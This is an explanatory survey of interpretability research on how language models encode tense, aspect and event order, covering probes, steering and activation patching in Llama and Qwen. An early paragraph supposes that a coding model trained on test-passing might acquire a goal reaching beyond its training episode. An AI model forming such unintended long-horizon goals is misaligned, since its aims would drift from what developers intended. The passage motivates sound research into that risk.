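# Tense, aspect and event ordering in language model representations

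## Tense, aspect and event order, and how researchers look for them inside a model

Tense places an event in time, and aspect presents it as finished, under way or still relevant. Language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to use these forms fluently by predicting what comes next in large amounts of text. A model turns each sentence into long lists of numbers, and researchers can search those numbers for information about time to study how the model handles these forms internally. One question is whether a model represents "the code works" differently from "the code will keep working". The second sentence adds persistence, meaning that the state continues after the moment spoken of.

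Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, ask this because of how training works. Developers reward or penalise a model for its behaviour over a limited stretch of activity, called an episode. A coding model rewarded whenever its code passes the tests might end up with the goal that the code pass now, or with the goal that it keep working after the episode ends. Under the second goal, it would matter who edits the code next week. A goal limited in time needs concepts that separate now from later. If a model had a single concept covering both, training could hardly give it the time-limited goal without the longer-term one. Finding two concepts would not show whether the model has goals.

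### Tense

Tense is grammatical marking that places an event before, at or after the time of speaking, as in "the code worked", "the code works" and "the code will work". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014), English verb forms separate only past from non-past, and marking the future requires the auxiliary "will". Many linguists do not count the future as a pure tense, because "will" can also express volition, as in "He will go swimming in dangerous water". Present forms can also refer to the future, as in "The train departs at five o'clock tomorrow". The use of "will" therefore doesn't always match reference to future time, which matters a good deal for experiments on models.

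The time of an event and the time of speaking are enough to define past, present and future, but not to distinguish "the code worked" from "the code has worked", since both sentences place the event before the moment of speaking. In 1947 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach added reference time (R) to speech time (S) and event time (E). Reference time is roughly the standpoint from which the speaker views the event. In "the code worked", R is in the past with E, while in "the code has worked", R coincides with S, so the speaker looks back from the present. This explains why "I have lost my watch" sounds odd when followed by "but I have found it again", while "Yesterday, I lost my watch" sounds fine with the same ending.

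| Form | Order of the three times |
|---|---|
| The code works | E, R and S coincide |
| The code worked | E and R, then S |
| The code has worked | E, then R and S |
| The code had worked | E, then R, then S |
| The code will work | S, then E and R |
| The code will have worked | S, then E, then R |
| The code would work | R, then E, then S |

The scheme does not cover everything. "The code would have worked" needs more than one reference time. The perfect also has several uses, and the one that the linguist Bernard Comrie named the perfect of persistent situation is close to the question about code. For example, "the code has worked since March" describes a state that began in the past and still holds. Speakers usually add a word such as "keep" or "still" to say that a present state will continue beyond the moment of speaking.

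### Aspect and telicity

Aspect is the grammatical marking of whether an event is presented as a completed whole, as in progress, or as having a result that still matters. English has four aspectual forms. The simple form adds nothing to the tensed verb, the progressive uses "be" with an -ing form, the perfect uses "have" with a participle, and the perfect progressive combines the two. Each occurs in all three tenses, which gives twelve forms. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) lays them out in a grid for the verb "drive", and the grid below does the same for "work".

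| | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | worked | works | will work |
| Progressive | was working | is working | will be working |
| Perfect | had worked | has worked | will have worked |
| Perfect progressive | had been working | has been working | will have been working |

Few languages have such a regular grid, which is why Klerings and colleagues chose English. Mandarin Chinese, for example, has no tense endings and expresses temporal relations in other ways.

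The verb's meaning also contributes. Linguists call this lexical aspect, and most start from four classes that the philosopher Zeno Vendler described. A state, such as knowing the answer, holds without requiring any change. An activity, such as swimming, goes on for a while and could stop at any point. An accomplishment, such as building a house, is a process that leads to an endpoint. An achievement, such as arriving at a station, has an endpoint, but the verb's meaning doesn't include a process leading to it.

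Accomplishments and achievements are telic, meaning they have a built-in endpoint, while states and activities are atelic and have none. Adverbials give a rough test: "Sam wrote a letter in an hour" and "Sam swam for an hour" are natural, but "Sam swam in an hour" is not. Telicity belongs to the whole clause, though, and not to the verb alone. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (Friedrich, Xue and Palmer, 2022) gives the example that swimming in the lake is atelic and swimming across the lake is telic. A clause can also be telic without the event reaching its endpoint. "John was recovering" describes progress towards full health but leaves open whether John got there.

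The class can also change with the sense of the verb. Friedrich and colleagues contrast making a cake, which is an event, with making a great host, which is a state. Similarly, "work" describes an activity when a programmer works, but something closer to a state when code works, in the sense of doing what it should.

### Order among events

An event-order relation holds between two events and does not depend on the time of speaking. The basic relations are "precedes" and "overlaps". If the tests passed before the server crashed, that order stays the same whether someone reports it today or next year.

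These relations obey a few rules. If one event precedes another, the reverse does not hold. If the first event precedes the second and the second precedes the third, the first precedes the third. For any two events, either they overlap or one precedes the other. The philosopher Hans Kamp, building on Bertrand Russell, showed that rules like these are enough to construct a timeline from events alone. He treated each instant as a set of events that all overlap one another, to which no other event can be added without breaking that condition. If a deployment precedes a repair and an outage overlaps both, the timeline has two instants, the first containing the deployment and the outage and the second containing the outage and the repair.

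Tense and aspect give partial information about the order of events. In "the server had crashed when the tests passed", both events are past, and the past perfect shows that the crash came first. But most verbs in a story are in the simple past, which doesn't by itself show which event came first, so a model could recognise every tense correctly and still fail to reconstruct the sequence.

### Tools for looking inside a model

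Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one) a transformer keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. This vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

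h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the information at each token. A model that processes text from left to right computes identical vectors for "The code" in "The code works" and "The code will keep working", so the vectors can differ only from the third word on. Before the first layer, the vector for "working" reflects only that word, but in later layers it can also include information that attention has added from "will" and "keep".

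A linear probe tests whether some property is available in these vectors. The researcher collects many sentence pairs like this one, records the vectors at a chosen layer, labels them "now" or "later", and trains a simple classifier of the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector, W and b are learned numbers, and g turns the result into a prediction. The researcher then tests the classifier on new sentences. With two labels, the learned weights define a direction in the vector space along which the property varies. Researchers prefer linear probes because a more elaborate probe may itself compute the property from scattered clues, which would reveal little about how the model stores it.

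Even a simple probe can succeed by memorising. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training an identical probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. They called the difference selectivity. A common version shuffles the real labels, so that "now" and "later" are assigned to sentences at random. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clear separation on a parity-tracking task, where guessing yields 50%. The control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, and the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

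Steering changes a model's internal vectors rather than only reading them. One common method averages the vectors from the "will keep working" sentences, averages those from the "works" sentences, and takes the difference as a direction v. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If a model that was about to describe the code's present condition starts to talk about its future reliability, the direction has a causal effect on the output. However, Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

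A more local intervention, a form of activation patching, restores a corrupted activation to its original value. Suppose a model has processed "The code will keep working", and a researcher measures the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the code will run next month. The researcher then corrupts the input, for instance by substituting "The code works", and the probability drops. In a third run, the input stays corrupted, but the researcher puts back a single vector from the original run, such as the one at the sentence's last word in layer 12. If the probability recovers, that vector carried information the answer depended on. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information matters.

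All of these methods require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that splits a vector h into a much longer list of features z, few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds h from them. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the part that rebuilds the vector. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity among the features, with λ setting the balance. Researchers then inspect the texts on which each feature is most active and give it a name. One feature might respond to "will", and another to promises of reliability in any wording. The names are hypotheses. Barez and colleagues list ways in which the features can mislead: some duplicate each other, a specific feature can absorb a general one, and many may have no causal role in the model.

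### What a high probe score leaves open

In the pair about code, only one sentence contains "will", so a probe that detects only this word would separate the two types perfectly. The shuffled-label control would not reveal this, because shuffling breaks the link between label and word as well as the link between label and meaning. The probe would therefore appear highly selective.

A control has to target the particular shortcut a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to separate successful from failed internal states, and a state's position in the text partly predicted the answer. The experimenters therefore built a control by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance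 is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The same control fails for "works" against "will keep working", because every sentence with "will" has the same label and shuffling those labels changes nothing. The experimenter needs other sentences that refer to the future without "will", such as "the code stops working tomorrow".

The worry is justified for tense. Klerings and colleagues found that probes could already identify tense and aspect at the embedding layer, with F1 scores (which account for both missed cases and false alarms) above 90%. No attention has taken place at that layer, so the probe's input is in effect a bag of separate words.

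Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, tested whether vectors for whole sentences encode the tense of the main verb, past or present. None of the target verb forms in the test appeared in the training sentences. Averaging ready-made word vectors, ignoring word order, gave 89.1% accuracy. A recurrent network with random, untrained weights on top of such word vectors gave 89.2%, and training the same network to translate English into German raised this to only 90.5%. The answer could usually be guessed from the other verbs in the sentence, because the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences. The labels also contained errors, since they came from an automatic parser, and a hand check of 200 sentences found 85% of them correct.

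A probe can recover information that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both main verbs in every training pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one architecture with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training pairs had mixed tenses. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors cut that architecture's tense score from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

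Every probing result on time therefore requires a distinction between information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses. Steering, activation patching and amnesic probing can show use. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the probe's direction from the vector and checks whether the model's behaviour suffers. Barez and colleagues point out that a null result from this method is weaker evidence, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

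### Tense probing before 2025

Early work on sentence vectors and on BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, established that models encode the forms of tense and aspect but left it unclear whether they also encode the meaning. Kober, Bijl de Vroe and Steedman (2019) tested both in *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment*. A linear classifier on BERT's vectors could tell correct combinations such as "will visit" from wrong ones such as "will visiting" with 91% accuracy on average, compared with 61% for always giving the more common answer. They then built 11,138 sentence pairs to test inference. For example, "John is visiting London" implies that John has arrived there, but "John will visit London" does not. None of the seven models beat a rule that gives the usual answer for each pair of tenses. The rule reached an average precision of 0.35, the best model 0.31 and BERT 0.27. BERT's similarity score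 was 0.84 for "is visiting" and "has arrived" and 0.81 for "is visiting" and "will arrive", a tiny difference in the right direction. The test was harsh, however. It scored the word-vector models and BERT by similarity, which is the same in both directions, although implication is not. The two annotators had also initially disagreed on almost a fifth of the pairs.

Aspect got less attention. *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (2025) summarises work from 2022 in which transformers classified duration and perfectivity in English and French with over 80% accuracy. It also summarises a 2021 comparison in which transformers picked up explicit cues to telicity but struggled with resultative constructions. According to *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition* (2026), the models in that comparison relied heavily on surface cues such as the determiner after the verb.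 When Friedrich and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, they knew of no probing study of lexical aspect.

Few studies tested whether the model uses the information that probes find in it. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers and found that only 19% intervened on the model. According to Klerings and colleagues, earlier studies of tense also mostly treated it as a choice between past and present. A probe that separates "worked" from "works" can't show whether the model represents "will keep working" as a third category.

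## Separate directions for tense and aspect in Llama and Qwen

Klerings and colleagues treated the future as a separate category from the past and present. They looked for directions representing these three tenses and the four English aspects in two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They then used the directions they found to change the tense and aspect of sentences the models were writing. Both models came out in 2024 and are small compared with current ones, but they handle English tenses well enough for this experiment.

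### The sentences and the probes

Each sentence had to contain one verb and one unambiguous combination of tense and aspect. The experimenters took 692 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text, with verb labels from PropBank. Most of these were in the simple aspect, and some combinations had fewer than ten examples, so GPT-4o was used to write more than half of the final 1,543 sentences. The prompts asked for a hundred varied sentences in a named tense, and GPT-4o probably used "will" in nearly every future-tense sentence. After the experimenters cut back the common classes, the training set had 348 sentences per tense and 261 per aspect. The 281 test sentences came from BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks for language models.

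The probe needs one vector per sentence, so the experimenters pooled the token vectors. For a sentence of N tokens, the pooled vector is

h = (1/√N)(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N).

The sum of N unrelated vectors grows in length roughly as √N, so dividing by √N keeps short and long sentences on a similar scale. Dividing by N would give the plain average, in which a single "will" counts for much less in a long sentence. Plain sums and sums divided by √N produced the best probes. The last token's vector alone was slightly less informative.

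At their best layers, the probes reached F1 scores of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect in both models. For the twelve combinations they reached 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen. The arithmetic of pooling explains why scores are already above 90% at the embedding layer. Pooling and probe are both linear, so the probe's score for a category is

Wh = (1/√N)(Wh₁ + Wh₂ + … + Wh_N).

Each token contributes separately to the probe's output, and at the embedding layer its contribution depends only on the token itself. A probe can do well there mostly by giving "will" a large weight for the future and "been" a large weight for the perfect forms. Scores improve in later layers, most of all for the twelve combinations of tense and aspect, so context helps with forms that spread over several words, such as "has been driving".

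Other work confirms that surface markers can predict temporal orientation accurately. In *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings*, Cleveland and Bearman (2026) counted parts of speech, grammatical dependencies and seven patterns with future reference in 1,799 sentences, about 80% of them from State of the Union addresses. A classifier trained on these counts, without a language model or word vectors, identified whether a sentence was mainly about the past, present or future with 92% accuracy. This is harder than identifying the tense of a single verb, and the sentences were longer. In a language with richer verb endings, single words can be enough. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in classifying the tense of Polish verb forms from their word vectors, compared with 49% for always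 guessing the most common tense.

### How to compute a direction for each class

A probe finds a boundary between classes. To study how the classes are positioned relative to one another, Klerings and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). The method is designed to find a vector for a concept such as "animal", so that projecting the vocabulary onto it separates animal words from the rest and puts all animal words at about the same point. Klerings and colleagues applied it to whole sentences, with one vector for each tense and each aspect.

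For one class, say the future, let m be the mean of its sentence vectors and C their covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors scatter around the mean in each coordinate and which coordinates vary together. The unit direction u and the final class vector ℓ are

u = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖ and ℓ = (u·m)u.

Multiplying m by C⁺ shrinks the coordinates in which the class varies widely, so the direction depends more on those where its members have similar values. C⁺ is a pseudo-inverse, used because a few hundred sentences cannot vary in all of the several thousand dimensions, which means the ordinary inverse does not exist. Dividing by the length gives a unit vector, which the second formula then scales by how far the class mean extends in that direction.

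For example, suppose the representations have two dimensions and the future sentences have mean m = (3, 1), measured from the average of all sentences. Their variance is 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Then C⁺m = (3/4, 1/1) = (0.75, 1), which has length 1.25, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the mean is u·m = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the class vector is ℓ = (1.56, 2.08). The mean points mostly along the first coordinate, but the class vector points more along the second because the future sentences vary less there. In a real model, a high-variance coordinate might reflect the topic of the sentence.

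Standard discriminant analysis also uses the spread between classes, but this variant leaves it out and computes each class's vector without using the other classes' vectors. Klerings and colleagues argue that any arrangement among the vectors therefore comes from the model, not the method.

### The clusters and the angle

Projected onto the class vectors, Qwen's test sentences formed three visible groups for tense and four for aspect. Differences between the classes accounted for 72% of the variance for tense and 70% for aspect in Qwen, and for 63% and 62% in Llama. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how close each point is to its own group and to other groups, was only between 0.22 and 0.39, so the groups are distinguishable but not sharply separated. They also come from the embedding layer, so they don't show how the model interprets the words in context.

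The experimenters built one axis for tense and one for aspect so they could compare the two. The tense axis is the future vector minus the past vector, and the aspect axis is the progressive vector minus the perfect vector. The cosine of the angle between the axes was 0.02, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they meet at a right angle. In a plot of Llama's layer 7 along these axes, the sentences separate by tense in one direction and by aspect in the other.

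The cosine of 0.02 comes from a single pair of contrasts. An appendix reports larger averages over all contrasts at the layers where steering worked best, 0.045 for Llama and 0.118 for Qwen. The paper justifies using one pair by saying that all tense contrasts lie on one line. That is true only if the past, present and future vectors lie on a line, but the differences between three vectors generally span a plane. The 0.02 figure also leaves out the future-minus-present contrast, which is the relevant one for "the code works" and "the code will keep working".

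If directions u and v are perpendicular, adding u to a vector h leaves its coordinate along v unchanged, since (h + αu)·v = h·v. With a cosine of 0.118, about 12% of a shift along one direction appears along the other. But according to *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), perpendicular directions do not show that two concepts are logically unrelated, statistically independent in the data or causally independent inside the model.

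Random directions in spaces of this size are also usually close to perpendicular. As *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out, the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√n. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the deviation is about 0.016, so two arbitrary directions would often have a cosine as large as 0.02. For Qwen, which has 3,584 dimensions, the deviation is 0.017, and the average cosine of 0.118 is seven times that. The comparison is rough because a model's vectors do not spread evenly in all directions, but if anything, Qwen's tense and aspect axes overlap more than chance would suggest.

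The same critique applied the method of Park and colleagues to concepts that should not be perpendicular. Joy and sadness, which are opposites, came out nearly perpendicular, as did categories filled with random objects. A model's untrained output vectors showed the same pattern. Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In their controls, the right angles disappeared when they paired concepts with randomly chosen parent categories, and also when they shuffled the vectors among words and estimated parent and child categories from separate samples. These checks support their claim about hierarchies such as animal and mammal, but Klerings and colleagues ran no comparable control for tense and aspect.

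Part of the dispute concerns a transformation that Park and colleagues apply to the space before measuring angles. They say it works only for a model's final layer, and they call the geometry of the inner layers, where Klerings and colleagues took their measurements, an open question. Nearly perpendicular representations also appeared in the simulations in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), whether or not the concepts depended on each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that stores a feature and the direction that reads it out can be almost perpendicular unless both vectors' lengths are kept near 1. The angle between two fitted directions is therefore weak evidence about how a model organises time. A better test is to change one property and check whether the other changes too.

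### Steering the sentences

Klerings and colleagues compared three ways of changing the residual stream at one layer, at the last token, at each step of generation. Below, t is the unit direction of the target (say, future), s is that of the source (say, past), and α sets the strength. The last column gives a worked example with h = (2, 1), s = (1, 0), t = (0, 1) and α = 3.

| Method | New vector | Result |
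|---|---|---|
| Add the target | h + αt | (2, 4) |
| Add the target, subtract the source | h + αt − αs | (−1, 4) |
| Add the target, remove the source's projection | h + αt − (h·s)s | (0, 4) |

The second method subtracts a fixed amount regardless of how strongly the source is present, which overshoots to −1 in this case, while the third subtracts exactly the amount present.

The models performed three tasks. In the first, they generated a sentence freely in response to one of 83 prompts. In the repetition task, the prompt showed two sentences, each with its copy, and the model had to copy a third. The temporal translation task used the same layout, but the examples changed the verb form, for instance from "I have been walking through the park" to "I have walked through the park". In these last two tasks, which are few-shot because their prompts contain worked examples, the prompt often requires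 one verb form while the added steering vector makes another more likely.

Steering success is the share of outputs in which a probe detects the target tense or aspect. The degenerate rate is the share that lack a verb or are too repetitive. Efficacy is the share that are successful and not degenerate, and selectivity is the share that meet both conditions and also keep their label for the other property. Suppose steering toward the future tense succeeds in 80 of 100 outputs, 10 of the 80 are degenerate, and 40 of the remaining 70 keep their aspect. Efficacy is then 70% and selectivity is 40%.

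Steering efficacy on free sentences was 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen for tense, and 66% and 51% for aspect. The few-shot tasks were much harder, with efficacy ranging from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen. All of these figures come from the best setting in a search over layers and strengths, so they measure steering after tuning. The best layers were 11 to 13 for tense in Llama, 14 to 19 for aspect in Llama, and 20 to 24 for both in Qwen. Qwen needed strengths of 100 or more, while 5 to 25 was enough for Llama, probably because Qwen's internal vectors are longer.

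Selectivity averaged below 50%, and the paper concludes that steering one property often changes the other even though their directions are nearly at right angles. The figure is low partly because of how selectivity is defined. A sentence that steering failed to change counts against both selectivity and efficacy, so selectivity can never exceed efficacy. But if the model used tense and aspect independently, selectivity should have stayed close to efficacy.

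Subtracting the source direction made steering worse on average, by 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen, while removing only the projection mostly reversed the decline. The paper gives two incompatible explanations. The first, in its analysis of steering positions, is that removing the source should help if the directions are truly perpendicular, so the lack of benefit suggests they may not be fully independent. The conclusion instead attributes the lack of benefit to the directions being approximately perpendicular. The data don't show which explanation is right.

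### What else changed in the text

Steering often changed the topic as well as the verb. When asked for a single sentence, Llama wrote about the sun setting over the ocean without steering. Steered towards the present, it wrote a first-person sentence about being 25 and a long-time vegetarian, and steered towards the future, it wrote about a new policy for schools. The directions may carry some of what people typically write about in each tense, such as self-description in the present and announcements in the future. Content changed less when the prompt specified it. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, averaged 0.56 between steered and unsteered outputs for free sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for temporal translation.

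An output that passes the metrics may still not be the intended one. One repetition prompt ended with "He has thought about this". When steered towards the past, Llama produced "He had not thought about anything else", which has a past-tense verb but also adds a negation and changes the meaning. Outputs stayed fluent in most settings, but fluency collapsed when the experimenters steered aspect in Qwen's free sentences.

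In a small hand-checked set of three examples per few-shot task, steering worked best at the token just before the verb. For a prompt that led Llama to copy "It is snowing", steering there produced "It was snowing". Steering at the first verb token came too late to change anything, and steering towards the end of the sentence produced "It was a day" and a new topic. Intervening on the prompt tokens instead worked only for repetition, and only if the intervention covered every verb token. The directions therefore have their clearest effect when the model chooses a verb form, which fits a representation of which form comes next at least as well as a representation of when the event happens.

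The experimenters scored success by feeding each finished sentence back into the model without steering and applying their own tense and aspect probes, which leaves the same doubt. This method avoids the worst kind of circularity, because the probes read the new text, not the added vector. But if the probes largely respond to words such as "will" and "had", they will count a sentence as future because it contains "will". The 94% and 96% figures are good evidence that steering changes verb forms, but little evidence that the model now treats the event as lying in the future or would draw the right conclusions from a change of aspect.

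In one output steered towards the future, Llama wrote "I'm going to the store to buy some milk". The verb is in the present progressive, and the sentence can describe a trip under way or a plan for later. The steering may have failed to produce the future tense, or the direction may cover more than the word "will".

### "The train leaves tomorrow"

A sentence such as "the train leaves tomorrow" can distinguish the two possibilities because it is present in form but refers to the future. Klerings and colleagues give a similar sentence, "Tomorrow I leave for Paris", as one reason why their clusters have unclear boundaries. They tried to filter such cases out of their data, and left it to later work to test whether models represent "past" in the same way for "he was" and for "yesterday".

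A full test would cross form with time:

| | Present time | Future time |
|---|---|---|
| Present form | The office is open now | The office is open tomorrow |
| Form with "will" | The office will be open by now | The office will be open tomorrow |

A direction may reflect a verb's form or the time it refers to, and sentences in which the two differ can show which. A probe that pools the whole sentence could get the time from the word "tomorrow", so it is better to probe the verb. In "Today the office is open" and "Tomorrow the office is open", the vector for "is" starts out identical. If it moves towards the future direction only in the "tomorrow" sentence, the model has combined the adverb with the verb, and the direction reflects time. If it stays with the present sentences at every layer, the direction reflects form. *Temporal Information and Event Markup Language* (2021) provides a way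 to label such data. It marks the time that a clause refers to and leaves the verb's form to other tools, partly because Polish, like English, uses present forms for future events.

Linguists call present forms with future reference futurates. Rullmann, Huijsmans and colleagues (2021), in *Why Plain Futurates Are Different*, distinguish the plain kind ("The Red Sox play the Yankees tomorrow") from the progressive kind ("are playing"). The published version (2022) argues from a questionnaire study that the plain kind presupposes a schedule and the progressive kind does not. This is why "the code works tomorrow" sounds odd and "the licence expires tomorrow" does not. A test that used only plain futurates therefore could not separate being in the future from being on a timetable. A model could still represent a meaning common to all future forms, since Copley argues in *The semantics of the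 future* that futurates, "will" and "going to" all make claims about every member of some set of possible futures.

The closest evidence from 2026 is in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues. They gave models prompts of the form "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the second group is more probable is the year that the model treats as current when choosing a tense. Across 13 models without chat training, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

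The prompt contains no verb, so this choice of tense cannot depend on detecting one. A search in OLMo2-7B found a single direction that controls the choice, present at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22. Replacing the coordinate along that direction with its value from a different year changed the predicted tense to match that year. The same search found no such direction in an untrained model.

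However, the models' verb forms did not follow the date they gave. When a prompt specified a different current year, the models stated that year in 94.6% of cases across 351 target years, but their verbs implied it in only 1.7%. A model told that it is 2050 will usually give 2050 as the current year but still tend to continue "In 2040 there" with "will". Retraining on data with shifted years made the verbs match in one of eight models. Counts of which verbs follow "In [year] there" in the training data came close to OLMo2's predictions, so the choice of tense seems to depend largely on learned associations between years and verbs.

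These models thus represent grammatical form and time separately, at least when distinguishing past from non-past. van Adrichem and colleagues grouped present and future together because English verbs often do not separate them. For example, "In 2025 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled". Their experiment therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes present time from future time. Other languages mark that boundary differently, and *TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) examined tense in eight of them.

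## Tense across eight languages in Llama

English usually marks the future with one word, "will", so it is hard to tell from English alone whether a model represents future time or just that word. French and Spanish instead add an ending to the verb, and German uses the auxiliary "werden". Thai verbs do not change for tense, so speakers rely on particles and on words such as "yesterday". Tumurchuluun and colleagues studied these four languages along with English, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi in Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model that Klerings and colleagues steered in English.

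### Sentences with and without "yesterday"

The experimenters took simple clauses from Universal Dependencies, a collection of parsed text in many languages, and used software to put each main verb into the simple past, present and future. This gave 18,580 training sentences and 4,646 test sentences. They kept two parallel sets, one of bare sentences such as "We lacked sufficient information of an investigation" and one in which the same sentences begin with a word such as "Yesterday", "Usually" or "Tomorrow".

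With only the second set, a probe could succeed by detecting the added time word, such as "yesterday". On the bare sentences, it has to rely on the verb and its auxiliary, but it could still succeed by detecting surface cues such as the verb's ending or "will". The added word always agrees with the verb form, so neither set contains a sentence like "the train leaves tomorrow", where a present-tense verb describes a future event.

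Probes could decode tense from the early layers onward. They use only the vector at the main verb, not at any auxiliary, so they can distinguish "We lack" from "We will lack" only after attention has moved information from "will" to "lack".

When tested on languages they had not been trained on, the probes transferred best within a language family, and transfer peaked around layer 25 of 32. Probes trained on most other languages transferred poorly to Hindi and Thai. When a probe trained on seven languages was tested on the eighth, the past tense transferred best. Performance on the present and future fell towards chance for the Romance languages, especially French. The French result is surprising because the training data included three other Romance languages that also form the future with verb endings. Perhaps no single boundary fits both the English "will" and the Spanish endings, in which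 case the model would have several signals for the future, tied to different ways of marking it.

### Corrupting the tense and restoring it

The experimenters used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find out which layers affect the model's choice of verb. A typical prompt begins with a full sentence about a cat called Lily who relaxed on the mat and ate an apple, then repeats the sentence but stops just before "ate", which the model should supply.

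1. In the clean run, the experimenters record the probability of "ate".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the words that carry tense, and the probability drops.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but they overwrite the activations of one component S at layer ℓ with those from the clean run.

The recovery is

Δp(ℓ, S) = p_restored(ℓ, S) − p_corrupt.

If the probability of "ate" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 with noise and 0.45 after restoration at layer 16, the recovery is 0.35. The experimenters repeated this measurement with five prompts per tense and language, five draws of noise, and four components, including the attention output and the activations inside the MLP.

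Recovery from restoring the attention output peaked around layer 16 across languages and tenses. Restoring the MLP activations had a smaller effect near layer 15. Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that tense information emerges in the MLP near layer 15, that attention uses it in layers 15 to 18, and that later layers carry it forward. The exact order is uncertain because each restoration also covered the layers just before and after the chosen one.

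The prompt also contains the answer, so noise on "ate" destroys the word as well as its tense. In the published example, the model continued with "is" rather than "eats" after the noise, so restoring the activations may simply have brought back the word. A variant with an extra present-tense sentence in the prompt separates the two better, because there the noise changed the continuation from "ate" to "eats", the same verb in another tense.

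The researchers call the layers around 16 functionally necessary, but restoring clean activations there shows only that they are enough to recover some of the probability. Testing necessity would require removing them from a clean run. The future tense is also hard to compare with other tenses, because "will eat" is longer than "ate" and a sentence's total probability falls with every added token. For this reason, van Adrichem and colleagues left "will be" out of one of their comparisons.

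### Choosing features and filling in the blank

The experimenters next used sparse autoencoders to look for individual tense features. An existing set, trained mostly on English, reconstructed the model's vectors so poorly that inserting it cut accuracy on past-tense questions from 81% to 13%. They therefore trained their own on Wikipedia text in seven languages, not including German.

The researchers first sorted the feature activations into three clusters and checked how well these matched the three tenses. The match was best at layers 15 and 16. At those layers, they ranked features by how closely they aligned with the model's vectors for words such as "did" and "will", and separately by their weight in a tense probe. Features that ranked high on both lists became candidates. They then tried the candidates at various strengths on 30 practice questions per tense and kept those that raised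 accuracy.

One test question is "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with the options "barks", "barked" and "will bark". Each tense had 500 questions, and guessing would give 33% accuracy. Steering multiplied the chosen features by a factor α while the model answered. The table shows the percentage of correct English answers for α = 5 at layer 15.

| Correct answer | No steering | Past features | Present features | Future features |
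|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 81 | 84 | 77 | 83 |
| Present | 39 | 36 | 42 | 38 |
| Future | 76 | 85 | 81 | 87 |

The reported gain of up to 11% is in percentage points. Steering with future features raised accuracy on future questions from 76% to 87%. Steering both layers with present features raised accuracy on present questions from 39% to 50% but lowered it on past questions from 81% to 72%, as expected if the steering makes the model more likely to use present forms.

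Amplifying the past features, by contrast, raised accuracy on questions about tomorrow by nine points, three times the gain on past questions. If the features made "barked" more likely, accuracy there should have fallen. The rise may have occurred because all 15 features chosen for the past or the present are also among the 24 chosen for the future. They are therefore not separate controls for three tenses, and amplifying them may partly help the model match the verb to the adverb. Turning them down or off lowered accuracy on the target tense by at most three points, so the model does not depend on them alone. Tumurchuluun and colleagues write that the effect persists without words like "yesterday", but every question in this test contains such a cue.

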